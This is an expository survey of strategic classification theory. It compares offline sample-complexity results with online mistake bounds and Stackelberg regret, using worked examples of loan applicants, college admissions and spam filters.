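# Online and offline strategic classification compared: mistake bounds, Stackelberg regret and sample complexity

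## The two settings and what each one measures

Strategic classification is the problem of learning a yes-or-no rule when the people it judges can see the rule and change their data to get a yes. Banks face it when they use credit scores to decide loans, because applicants open or close credit cards to raise their scores without becoming better able to repay. Colleges face it too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that a student's success at school is closely correlated with the number of books in the parents' home. An admissions office could use that number as a predictor, but only until parents found out, because they could cheaply buy books that no one reads.

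A rule that fits past data may therefore fail once the public knows it. One solution is to keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues consider this fragile because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. The other is to choose a rule that will be accurate after everyone has adjusted to it.

Theorists study the difficulty of strategic classification in two settings. In the offline setting, applicants come from one fixed population, the learner studies a sample of them, and only the accuracy of the final rule counts. In the online setting, applicants arrive one by one in any order, even the worst one for the learner. The learner may revise the rule after each applicant, and every wrong decision counts.

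### The game

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player publicly commits to a move and the other then responds. The learner moves first by publishing a classifier h, a function that assigns yes or no to every possible set of features. The second player is an agent, the person or firm being classified, with true features x (such as a credit file) and a true label y (such as whether they will repay a loan). The agent reads h and presents either x or other features. The learner then applies h to the presented features and errs if the result differs from y.

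The label y stays the same whatever the agent presents, so agents can manipulate their score but not improve their label. An extra credit card, for example, changes the score but not the label. A student who studies harder, however, may become a better student, and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) treats such cases under a separate causal model.

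Agents are limited in what they can present because changing their features takes money and effort. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a yes is worth 1 to the agent and a no is worth −1, so an agent gains 2 by turning a no into a yes. An agent whose true features already get a yes keeps them. Any other agent finds the lowest-cost change that would get a yes, and makes it only if the cost is below 2. Theorists call this the agent's best response.

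The outcome depends only on which feature vectors an agent is willing to move to, and a graph can record these. In a manipulation graph, every possible feature vector is a node, and an edge runs from x to x' if an agent at x can present itself as x'. The number k is the largest number of edges leaving any node. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, build such a graph from costs by drawing an edge wherever the cost of the move is at most the value of being accepted. (Hardt and colleagues differ only when the two are equal, in which case their agent does not move.) The graph does not record the costs of the moves it allows, so an agent with several accepted options might choose any of them. Some authors fix a rule for such ties, while Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, let the agent pick whichever option is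 worst for the learner.

Given the graph, anyone can work out which true features end up with a yes under h. The induced classifier, written h̃, collects the answers:

h̃(x) = yes if h says yes at x or at some x' that an agent at x can reach, and no otherwise.

The strategic loss of h on an agent is then

ℓ(h, (x, y)) = 1 if h̃(x) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that manipulation only turns a rejection into an acceptance, so it hurts the learner only when the agent's true label is negative. When a qualified agent manipulates, it corrects what would have been a wrongful rejection.

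As an example, suppose a lender judges applicants by a single whole-number score. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points, and they are qualified if their true score is 60 or more. An applicant at 52 can present any score from 53 to 62, so k = 10. If the lender publishes a threshold of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more is accepted. In general, the induced classifier of a threshold is the threshold 10 points lower. The table shows five applicants who raise their scores only as much as they need to.

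| True score | Qualified? | Threshold 60: report and decision | Threshold 70: report and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | no | 60, admitted (error) | 52, rejected |
| 75 | yes | 75, admitted | 75, admitted |
| 58 | no | 60, admitted (error) | 58, rejected |
| 61 | yes | 61, admitted | 70, admitted |
| 45 | no | 45, rejected | 45, rejected |

Threshold 60 is the true rule, but it makes two errors. Threshold 70 makes none, but only because the applicant at 61, who is qualified, inflates their score to be accepted. Some researchers dislike solutions that require qualified people to game the system. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) therefore lets only agents with a negative label manipulate. In its running example, spammers disguise their emails and legitimate senders do not. Under that assumption, threshold 70 would reject the applicant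 at 61, and no threshold would classify all five applicants correctly.

### The offline goal

Offline, nature draws each agent (x, y) independently from a fixed distribution D. The quality of a classifier is its probability of error once agents have responded to it:

L(h) = Pr[h̃(x) ≠ y], for an agent (x, y) drawn from D.

The classifier that minimises L is the learner's equilibrium strategy in the Stackelberg game, the best rule to publish given that agents will answer it. The learner does not know D. It has a class H of candidate classifiers (all thresholds, for example) and a sample of agents with their labels, and it must return a classifier ĥ that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

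L(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of L(h) + ε.

The sample complexity is the smallest number of agents that suffices, for every distribution D, to keep the learned classifier's excess error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the sample is the five applicants above, the learner can compute every threshold's strategic loss on it. Thresholds 69, 70 and 71 make no errors on this sample, but only 70 is exactly right for the whole population, because 69 admits unqualified applicants with a true score of 59 and 71 rejects qualified ones with a true score of 60. A larger sample that includes scores of 59 and 60 would rule out 69 and 71. If such scores are rare, the learner may never see one, but then choosing 69 or 71 hardly matters, because L weights errors by how often they occur.

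A problem is realizable if some classifier in H makes no error once agents respond to it, and agnostic if such a classifier may not exist. Under manipulation, a problem may not be realizable even if H contains the true rule. If a regulator forbids thresholds above 65, H still contains the true threshold of 60, but the best permitted thresholds (63, 64 and 65) all wrongly admit the applicant at 58. In some cases no classifier is perfect. If a qualified agent at point a cannot move, and an unqualified agent at point b can present itself as a, then any classifier that accepts a admits both agents, and any classifier that rejects a turns away the qualified one.

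### The online goal

Online, there is no distribution. In each of T rounds the learner publishes a classifier h₁, h₂, and so on up to h_T, one agent responds to it, and the learner finds out that agent's true label. An adversary may choose the agents, with knowledge of how the learner works. The natural score is the number of errors, but an adversary could send agents that no classifier in H gets right, and the learner should not answer for those. So the usual measure subtracts the errors of the best fixed classifier. With OPT for that number,

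OPT = min over h in H of Σₜ ℓ(h, (xₜ, yₜ)),

Stackelberg regret(T) = Σₜ ℓ(hₜ, (xₜ, yₜ)) − OPT.

In the second term of Stackelberg regret, the agents respond to the comparison classifier rather than to the classifiers the learner published. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) compares this with external regret, which leaves the agents' original reports unchanged. In the realizable case, OPT is zero, so Stackelberg regret equals the number of mistakes. A learner's mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any realizable sequence.

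Suppose the five applicants now arrive in the order of the table, and the lender publishes a threshold of 60 for the first three rounds and 70 for the last two. The lender makes two mistakes, wrongly admitting the first and third applicants. Publishing 70 in every round would have led to no mistakes, so OPT is 0 and the Stackelberg regret is 2. Under the regulator's cap, a lender that published 60 three times and then 65 twice would also make two mistakes, but OPT would be 1, so the regret would be 1.

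The lender learns less than the table suggests. When the applicant at 52 faces threshold 60, the lender sees a report of 60 and knows only that the true score lies somewhere from 50 to 60. Once it finds out that the applicant was unqualified, it can conclude only that a faultless threshold must be above 60. If it had seen the true score of 52, it could have ruled out every threshold up to 62. The third applicant, at 58, also reports 60, so the lender learns nothing new. The true score would have ruled out every threshold up to 68. After three rounds, the lender's evidence is compatible with any threshold from 61 to 85, and its switch to 70 is a good guess.

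An offline learner can avoid this difficulty. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) describes both settings by one protocol of T rounds and lets the offline learner publish any rule while it trains. If it publishes a rule that accepts everybody, nobody has a reason to move and it sees every true score. On the five applicants that rule would make three errors, which count against an online learner but not an offline one, because the offline learner is judged only on the classifier it returns at the end. The number of mistakes an online learner makes also depends on timing. The paper distinguishes the case in which the learner sees the true features before it publishes, as when a customer states an income while asking about mortgage rates, from the harder case in which it must publish first.

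Dong and colleagues observe that if the agents in the online game are independent draws from one distribution and the regret per round shrinks towards zero, the learner's performance approaches that of the offline equilibrium classifier. The online guarantee is more demanding than the offline one because it must also hold when the agents follow no distribution.

### Benchmarks without manipulation

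If the manipulation graph has no edges, nobody can move, and both settings reduce to ordinary learning. The ordinary results are therefore lower limits for the strategic ones, and any difference between them is due to manipulation.

The key quantity in the offline setting is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, written d_V. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier that produces each possible yes-or-no labelling of them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single score either way but can never accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. Intervals, which accept a band of scores, have VC dimension 2, since no interval accepts the outer two of three scores and rejects the middle one.

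Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, set out the classical rates. Up to constant factors, the sample complexity is

(d_V + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case, and (d_V + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

For thresholds with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs roughly 400 samples in the realizable case and 40,000 in the agnostic case. In the realizable case, one error is enough to discard a candidate. A candidate with true error above ε makes no errors on m samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm), so a number of samples proportional to 1/ε makes this probability small. In the agnostic case, even the best candidate errs, so the learner has to compare error rates. A rate measured on m samples is off by about 1/√m, so the learner needs m to be around 1/ε² to detect a difference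 of ε.

A learner that returns whichever classifier in H makes the fewest errors on the sample attains the agnostic rate. In the realizable case, this learner can require a sample larger by a factor of log(1/ε), and so can any other proper learner, meaning one that must return a member of H. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed this factor with an improper learner, which may return a classifier from outside H.

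In the online setting, the oldest bound comes from the halving algorithm, which works for a finite class H in the realizable case. The learner keeps a list of the classifiers that have made no errors so far and predicts by their majority vote. Each mistake removes at least half the list. A perfect classifier always stays on it, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, no matter how long the sequence is or who chooses it.

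The best possible mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension, d_L, which is sometimes smaller than the halving bound. Nick Littlestone proved this in 1988. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree in which each node holds a point to classify, its two branches correspond to the labels yes and no, and for every path from top to bottom, some classifier in H agrees with all the labels on the path. Given such a tree of depth d, an adversary can force d mistakes by starting at the top, asking the learner to classify each point, declaring the answer wrong, and following the branch for the opposite label. Some classifier in H still fits all the labels at the end.

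Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d_L mistakes, where d_L is the Littlestone dimension of the class. For each new point, it splits the classifiers consistent with the labels so far into those that label the point positive and those that label it negative, and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If both groups had the same dimension d as the full set, the adversary could join their trees under the new point to get a tree of depth d + 1, contradicting the definition of d. So each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining classifiers by at least one.

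Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, computed the exact dimension of some simple classes. For a set of c thresholds, it is log₂ c rounded down, so a lender choosing among 100 thresholds can always limit its mistakes to six, as halving also guarantees. For the 5,051 intervals on 100 points, counting the empty one, halving guarantees at most 12 mistakes, while Daga and Ramu's formula gives 11.

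Halving fails in the agnostic case because a single noisy label can eliminate the best classifier, as *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) notes. A learner can instead lower a classifier's weight after each error, without ever removing it, and predict at random in proportion to the weights. For N classifiers, the expected regret is then at most √((T/2) ln N), a classic bound that *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) restates. With 100 thresholds and 10,000 applicants, the bound is about 152 more errors than the best threshold makes. The order of growth, √(T log|H|), is the best that a learner can guarantee for finite classes in general. For infinite classes, the optimal regret is of order √(d_L · T). Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues settled this question, open since 2009, in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*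 (2021).

Dividing mistakes and regret by T makes the online and offline settings comparable. In the realizable case, d_L mistakes in T rounds give an average error below ε once T exceeds d_L/ε. In the agnostic case, the average excess error falls below ε once T is of order d_L/ε². The offline bounds depend on ε in the same way but have a different dimension in place of d_L.

### A gap that exists before anyone manipulates

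The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension d_L, because any set the class shatters gives a shattered tree whose nodes at each level all hold the same point. A class that is learnable online is therefore also learnable offline. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) restates that a finite d_L yields an offline learner that needs on the order of (d_L + log(1/δ))/ε samples.

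The converse fails for threshold classifiers. Suppose scores and thresholds can be any real numbers between 0 and 100, and nobody manipulates. The VC dimension is still 1, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) builds the tree from successive midpoints. The adversary first sends an applicant with a score of 50. If the learner says yes, the adversary declares the applicant unqualified, so the threshold lies above 50, and sends a 75. If the learner then says no, the adversary declares this applicant qualified, so the threshold lies between 50 and 75, and sends a 62.5. The adversary can make the learner err in every round because the interval of possible thresholds halves each time but never becomes empty, so some threshold always fits all the labels. Randomizing helps the learner only a little, since an adversary that picks the labels by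 tossing a fair coin makes every learner wrong half the time on average.

The high number of errors is due to the order of arrival. Suppose the same applicants came in random order, and the learner always published the lowest score it had seen among qualified applicants. It would err only when a new applicant was qualified and scored lower than every earlier qualified applicant. Among n applicants in random order, the lowest-scoring qualified one comes last with probability at most 1/n, so the expected number of errors in T rounds is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is less than eight for a thousand applicants.

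Rounding the scores also makes the number of mistakes the adversary can force finite, but that number is still larger than the VC dimension. The adversary can force six mistakes with 100 possible thresholds and 16 with 100,000, which is a grid of a thousandth of a point. The VC dimension is 1 on both grids.

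## 2011 to 2016: computing an equilibrium classifier from past data

Much of the early work on the offline problem concerned spam. Email providers train their filters on old messages, but spammers can send test messages, see what gets through and change their wording. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) worked out which filter a provider should choose if it expects spammers to adapt in this way.

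### The spam filter as a two-level problem

In their model, the filter gives a message x the score w·x, where w is a list of weights, and blocks messages with positive scores. All senders, honest or not, form a single player, the data generator. Once the generator has seen w, it replaces each of the n old messages xᵢ with a new version xᵢ* so as to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ [ g(w·xᵢ*) + (ρ/2)‖xᵢ* − xᵢ‖² ].

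The function g is the sender's loss from a high score. The second term penalizes changes to the message, with a strength ρ that the modeller sets. The learner looks for the weights w that minimize its loss on the rewritten messages plus a penalty on large weights.

The problem has two levels because the learner cannot evaluate any w without first solving the generator's problem for it. Two-level problems are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves all of them in reasonable time. Brückner and Scheffer avoid part of the difficulty by assuming that g is smooth and convex. The generator's best reply is then

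xᵢ* = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −g′(w·xᵢ*)/ρ.

Senders move each message in the direction opposite to the filter's weights, and stop when lowering the score further is no longer worth the change to the message. The learner can replace the senders' problem with the n equations that describe these changes, one per message. This leaves a one-level problem that standard software can handle, though the software may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

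Brückner and Scheffer tested three versions of the filter. In the logistic and linear versions, named after the form of g, all senders want a low score, whatever they are sending. In the worst-case version, senders try to hurt the filter as much as possible. The main baselines were a standard support vector machine (SVM), which ignores manipulation, and their own 2009 model, in which the filter and senders move simultaneously.

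The data were four email collections, ranging from 75,496 to 169,612 messages. The researchers trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000, repeating this 20 times with different samples. They tested the filters on the later messages in chronological order, in 20 batches per collection. Over the 80 batches, the logistic version did significantly better than the SVM in 69 and significantly worse in 6. It did better than the simultaneous-move model in 16 batches and worse in 14. The worst-case version did better than the SVM in 50 batches and worse in 8, but it did worse than the simultaneous-move model in 57 and better in only 2. Filters that expected manipulation did much better than the SVM, but it made little difference whether they assumed that senders moved second.

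The senders of these old emails were adapting to the filters of their day, not to the ones under test. The experiment therefore measures how well a filter keeps working over time, not how it performs at equilibrium. In the one collection that covers only three months, most methods performed about equally well.

Later researchers found a case of the two-level problem that they could solve exactly. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, describe a line of work, begun in 2020, in which the learner predicts a number and both sides have squared losses. Suppose the learner would predict p for an agent's true features, and the agent would like the prediction to be z. After the agent responds, the prediction is

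(p + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ,

where γ is the price of changing features. Larger weights give agents more influence over the result. A change of variables turns the learner's task into an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere, and algorithms can find its global optimum. The 2026 algorithm matches the accuracy of earlier ones in less time.

### From the sample to the population

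Brückner and Scheffer compute an equilibrium for the training messages but prove nothing about new ones. In a 2016 conference paper, Hardt and colleagues define the equilibrium for the whole population, so they also have to work out how many examples the learner needs.

"Strategic Classification" defines two games. In the full-information game, the learner knows the cost function c, the distribution D and the true label y of every agent. It publishes a classifier h, and each agent with features x presents its best response, Δ(x). The learner's payoff is its accuracy, Pr[h(Δ(x)) = y]. The agents' payoff is the average of h(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), where a yes counts as 1 and a no as −1. The best accuracy any classifier can achieve in this game is called the strategic maximum.

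In the learning game, the learner knows only the cost function c. It receives m labelled examples drawn from D and publishes a classifier, and then the agents respond. The examples contain the agents' true features, because nobody manipulates them until the classifier is public. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's accuracy is within ε of the strategic maximum.

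The learner's classifier is compared with every possible classifier. In ordinary learning, matching the best of these would be impossible if features can take infinitely many values, because the class of all classifiers then has infinite VC dimension and a sample reveals nothing about points outside it. Manipulation can make the task easier, because the learner has to treat agents alike if they can imitate each other.

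### Why one threshold is enough

Hardt and colleagues obtain their main result for separable costs, which have the form

c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}.

Here c₂(x') is the cost assigned to the features an agent presents, and c₁(x) is the amount subtracted for the features it already has. Every value of c₁ must also be a value of c₂, so that every agent can present some features at no cost. In the example of parents who buy books to impress a college, both functions give the total price of the books. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going from 100 to 50 costs nothing.

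Suppose the learner publishes any classifier h, however complicated. An agent at x ends up with a yes if some accepted x' costs it less than 2, the gain from turning a no into a yes. With a separable cost, this means c₂(x') < c₁(x) + 2. Only the cheapest accepted x' matters, because if the agent cannot afford that one, it cannot afford any. Let s be the lowest value of c₂ among the accepted feature vectors. Then the agent gets a yes exactly when

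c₁(x) > s − 2.

The rule "accept x' if c₂(x') ≥ s" accepts exactly the same agents as h, because the lowest value of c₂ among its accepted points is also s. The learner therefore only needs to consider rules of this form, which means choosing a single number, s.

For each agent in the sample, the algorithm tries the highest cutoff that the agent would be willing to reach. It also tries rejecting everyone. It counts how many sampled agents each candidate would misclassify after they respond, and publishes the candidate with the fewest errors. No other cutoff can do better, because the error count changes only when the cutoff passes one of the cutoffs already tried. With m agents there are m + 1 candidates, so even a simple implementation needs only about m² checks.

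Hardt and colleagues prove that the algorithm succeeds whenever

2√(ln(m+1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 395,000 examples, but the constants are loose. All the induced classifiers are thresholds on c₁, a class with VC dimension 1, so by the classical agnostic rate the learner needs on the order of 400 examples.

The bound does not depend on how the true labels are arranged. It holds even if qualified and unqualified agents follow a pattern that no computer could learn efficiently, because the learner does not have to find that pattern. A college might also want to reuse one sample for several purposes, such as predicting grades and picking basketball players. For this, Hardt and colleagues prove a second bound that holds for all labellings in a class at once and requires more examples for richer classes.

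### A case with two features

Suppose a college sees each applicant's exam mark, from 0 to 10, and the number of books at home, in hundreds. Coaching raises the mark by one point at a cost of 1 without making anyone a better student, and a hundred books cost 0.5. An applicant is qualified if their true mark is at least 6. The cost is linear, a special case of separable:

c(x, x') = max{0, (mark' − mark) + 0.5 × (books' − books)}.

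An applicant's worth is their mark plus half the number of their books, and c₁ and c₂ both equal this worth. The last two columns of the table show the highest cutoff on worth that each applicant can reach, and the errors the college would make on these six applicants if it published that cutoff.

| Mark | Books (hundreds) | Worth | Qualified? | Cutoff just below | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
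| 8 | 2 | 9 | yes | 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | no | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 7.5 | yes | 9.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | yes | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | no | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | no | 6.5 | 3 |

The algorithm publishes a cutoff just below 9 because it makes only one error, admitting the applicant with a mark of 4 and 800 books, while rejecting everyone makes three. Publishing the true rule, a mark of at least 6, would also make three errors. The easiest way to satisfy that rule is to have a mark of 6 and no books, which is worth 6, so everyone worth more than 4 would get in. That includes all six applicants, three of whom are unqualified.

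Every classifier makes at least one error here, although the true rule would make none without manipulation. Hardt and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm comes close to the strategic maximum, but that maximum may be low.

The example also shows a weakness of separable costs. If the classifier is the true rule, the applicant with a mark of 4 can sell 400 books and buy two marks with the money, at no net cost. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, show that under any separable cost, at least one of the two moves between any pair of points is free. If staying put is free, then c₂(x) ≤ c₁(x) for every x. For any two points x and x', c₂(x') − c₁(x) and c₂(x) − c₁(x') therefore add up to at most zero, so at least one is zero or negative, and the move in that direction is free. They consider this unrealistic. A student who averages 80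 in mathematics and 95 in literature would have to work to appear as 95 and 80, and so would a student who started from the opposite marks.

### General costs

Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to costs that are the minimum of r separable functions, as when an agent can choose the cheapest of r ways to change its features. The learner then sets r cutoffs, and a feature vector must pass all of them. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to r, up to logarithmic factors, but the running time on m examples is of order mʳ. Any cost function on a finite set X of feature vectors is a minimum of at most |X|² separable ones, so the method applies to all of them, though for most the running time would be impractical.

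Probably no fast method works for every cost function. Hardt and colleagues prove that computing the strategic maximum to within 1/|X|^η is NP-hard for any constant η > 0, even if the learner knows every label, all feature vectors are equally common and the cost is a metric (it behaves like a distance).

They start from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. For a formula with q clauses, they construct a population in which the learner can improve on rejecting everyone only if the formula is satisfiable:

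- For each pair of clauses there is a group of qualified agents with weight 2K, where K is a large number. The learner cannot accept their true features, because a huge group of unqualified agents could copy them.
- The learner can admit such a group only by accepting a "door", a feature vector that stands for one term from each of the two clauses. A door exists only if its two terms do not contradict each other.
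- Each door also admits the unqualified agents attached to its two terms, who have weight K(q − 1 − 1/q) per term.

If the learner can pick one term from every clause without contradiction, it gains 2K for each of the q(q − 1)/2 pairs, or Kq(q − 1) in total. It loses q × K(q − 1 − 1/q) = Kq(q − 1) − K, so its net gain is K, apart from a negligible number of agents at the doors. Any other choice of doors loses at least as much as it gains. An algorithm that could compute the strategic maximum accurately would therefore also solve 3SAT.

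The theorem concerns computing time, not the number of examples. It also leaves open whether a fast algorithm could come within a fixed margin, such as one percentage point, because it proves hardness only for a margin that shrinks as the set of feature vectors grows.

A weaker goal is a classifier that no small change improves. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that changes its decision on one feature vector at a time and stops when no such change helps. They prove that finding a stopping point is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as a family of local search problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. This also holds when the cost is a metric.

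Restricting the classifiers can help. Sundaram and colleagues study linear classifiers with non-separable costs given by a norm of the change. If everyone wants a yes equally and some linear classifier makes no errors, a learner can find one in polynomial time. If agents differ arbitrarily in how much they want a yes, and some would prefer a no, the problem becomes NP-hard. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) replace the agent's all-or-nothing response with a smooth approximation, which lets them train a classifier by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. Podimata notes in her survey that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

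### Spam on a social network

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post tips about places. The data set has 7,076 tips, half of them spam. They kept the 15 of 60 features that best distinguished spam and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

They chose a linear cost to reflect what a spammer loses by changing a tip. Removing a link or a phone number defeats the purpose of the spam, so they set the cost of reducing these features at 1 per unit. Raising the number of followers also cost 1 per unit, and adding words or capital letters cost 0.1. They describe these values as rather arbitrary.

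The researchers simulated the manipulation of real tips. To avoid favouring their own algorithm, they gave it only a randomly distorted version of the linear part of the agents' cost function, leaving out a squared-distance term that is not separable. They also varied how far agents were willing to move. The algorithm was more accurate than a linear SVM even when agents moved only a little and the cost estimate was quite inaccurate. The SVM was better when there was no manipulation, and a hybrid that mixed the SVM's weights into the assumed cost was often a good compromise.

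### Clean data and free mistakes

Dong and colleagues point out that the work of 2011 and 2016 assumes that the game takes place once, and that the learner has access to true features and knows the agents' costs, which are the same for everyone. In practice, most organisations that would want such a classifier already have one, and their records come from people who were responding to it.

Suppose the college in the example published its best cutoff, just below 9, last year, and now runs the algorithm again on the applications it received. The applicants worth 8, 7.5 and 7 each spent enough to reach the cutoff, so all three are recorded at just below 9. The algorithm treats these figures as true and calculates that a cutoff just below 11 would make only one error. But when the college publishes the new cutoff, the applicants worth 7.5 and 7 can no longer reach it, although both are qualified.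 The college now makes two errors instead of one because it has corrected for the same manipulation twice.

The college could get clean data by admitting everyone for a year. In the offline game, that year's errors would not count, but a real college would have admitted three unqualified students out of six.

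## 2018 to 2021: learning linear classifiers from a stream of agents

A learner that cannot admit everyone for a year has to learn from people who are already responding to its current rule. Between 2018 and 2021, three groups of researchers studied this problem for linear classifiers, which give an agent with features x the score w·x, where w is a list of weights, and accept the agent if the score is high enough. Dong and colleagues assume that agents want the highest score they can get, so a small change in the classifier has a small effect on behaviour. The later groups assume that agents only want to be accepted. A small change in the classifier can then make an agent change its features sharply or stop trying to change them, and the methods that work under the first assumption fail.

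### Agents who want a high score

Dong and colleagues keep the usual online protocol, but their adversary picks each agent without seeing the learner's earlier choices. An agent with a negative label reports the features x̂ that maximise w·x̂ minus the cost of moving there from its true features x. An agent with a positive label reports x.

The learner never sees the agents' true features or their cost functions, which may differ from agent to agent. It has to infer what it needs from the agents' choices, which economists call revealed preferences.

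Dong and colleagues use the logistic loss or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x̂)) with y equal to 1 or −1, instead of counting errors. Both losses are convex in w if the report x̂ stays fixed, so a learner can reach the minimum by gradient descent. But the report changes with w, and the loss may then no longer be convex.

A one-feature example shows when this happens. Suppose a move of size m costs m²/2. An agent facing weight w gains wm − m²/2, so the best move is m = w, which raises the score by w². The hinge loss on an unqualified agent at x is then max(0, 1 + wx + w²), which is convex in w. The loss on a truthful qualified agent, max(0, 1 − wx), is also convex. But if qualified agents manipulated too, the loss on them would be max(0, 1 − wx − w²). At x = 0, this loss is 1 when w = 0 and 0 when w = 1 or w = −1, so it is not convex.

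The assumption that only unqualified agents manipulate therefore keeps the learner's problem convex.

Their general theorem covers costs that depend only on the move, as f(x̂ − x). The function f must be convex, positive for every real move, and homogeneous of some degree q > 1, so that doubling the move multiplies the cost by 2^q. The score of an unqualified agent after its best response is then

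w·x̂ = w·x + s f\*(w), with 1/q + 1/s = 1,

where f\*(w) is the largest net gain that any move can bring. This quantity is always convex in w, and so are both losses. Squared distances satisfy the conditions, and so does any norm raised to a power above one.

A cost proportional to distance (q = 1) does not, because each further unit of movement brings the same gain at the same cost, so the agent either stays put or wants to move infinitely far. The agent also wants to move infinitely far if the classifier rewards movement in a direction that has no cost.

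### Learning from the loss alone

With a convex loss, the learner would ideally update its weights by gradient descent. When an agent is qualified, the learner can compute the gradient, because the agent would have reported the same features under any weights. When an agent is unqualified, the learner observes only the loss at its current weights. It cannot compute the loss at slightly different weights, because that depends on the agent's features and costs, which it has not seen.

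Dong and colleagues deal with this by adapting a technique that Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan published in 2005. The learner publishes w + ru instead of w, where u is a random direction and r a small distance. If it then suffers loss c, it uses (d/r)·c·u as its estimate of the slope, where d is the number of features. With one feature, u is either 1 or −1, each with probability one half, so the average of the estimate is

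(loss at w + r − loss at w − r) / 2r,

which is the ordinary approximation to a slope. A single estimate may be far off, but the errors cancel out over many rounds.

The distance r involves a trade-off. A small r makes the estimates wild, because the learner divides by it, and a large r means publishing weights some way from the ones the learner thinks best. The best compromise shrinks r in proportion to T^(−1/4). The expected Stackelberg regret depends on the share of agents who are unqualified, and hence strategic:

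- If none are, the regret is of order √T, as in ordinary online learning.
- If a constant share are, it is of order √d · T^(3/4).
- If the share shrinks like T^(−γ), it is of order √d · T^(1−(1+γ)/4), which lies between the other two.

For a constant share, the average regret per round falls below ε once T is of order d²/ε⁴. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about a million agents, ignoring constants. Dong and colleagues note that another algorithm has regret of order d^9.5 · √T even if every agent is strategic. This bound grows more slowly with T, but with ten features it is better only after about 10³⁶ agents, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

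The guarantees are for the hinge or logistic loss, and the agents' assumed behavior is a little odd, because a spammer whose message already gets through would keep editing it to push the score further from the boundary. Dong and colleagues say that their approach rules out agents who care only about the decision, and they list that case as an open problem.

### Two kinds of regret

Chen and colleagues studied this case in 2020. In their model, an agent can report any features within a distance α of its true ones, and the learner's loss is the number of classification errors it makes. The learner knows α but not the agents' exact preferences, and it never sees the true features.

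Their paper first asks which kind of regret the learner should try to keep low. External regret is the standard measure in online learning. It compares the learner's errors with those of the best fixed classifier on the recorded reports:

external regret(T) = Σₜ [error of hₜ on the report made to hₜ] − min over h of Σₜ [error of h on the report made to hₜ].

Stackelberg regret replaces the last term with the error of h on the report that the agent would have made to h. The five loan applicants show the difference. The lender published threshold 60 for three rounds and then 70 for two, and recorded the reports 60 (unqualified), 75 (qualified), 60 (unqualified), 70 (qualified) and 45 (unqualified). The table shows how some thresholds do on these reports and how they would have done if the lender had published them from the start.

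| Threshold | Errors on the records | Errors once published |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 2 |
| 61 | 0 | 2 |
| 65 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |

The two unqualified applicants, whose true scores are 52 and 58, reported 60 only because the threshold was 60. Threshold 61 makes no errors on these records, but if the lender had published it, both applicants would have reported 61.

A lender that trusts its records can keep making this mistake. Suppose it always publishes the lowest threshold that fits them, and applicants with a true score of 58 keep arriving. The first reports 61, so the lender raises the threshold to 62. The next reports 62, so the lender raises it to 63, and so on. The lender makes eight mistakes before it sets the threshold at 69, which these applicants cannot reach.

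The lender in this example eventually reaches a good threshold, but Chen and colleagues prove that in other cases it never does. They construct a problem in which every sequence of classifiers with sublinear external regret (average regret per round becomes negligible as T grows) has Stackelberg regret proportional to T, and every sequence with sublinear Stackelberg regret has external regret proportional to T.

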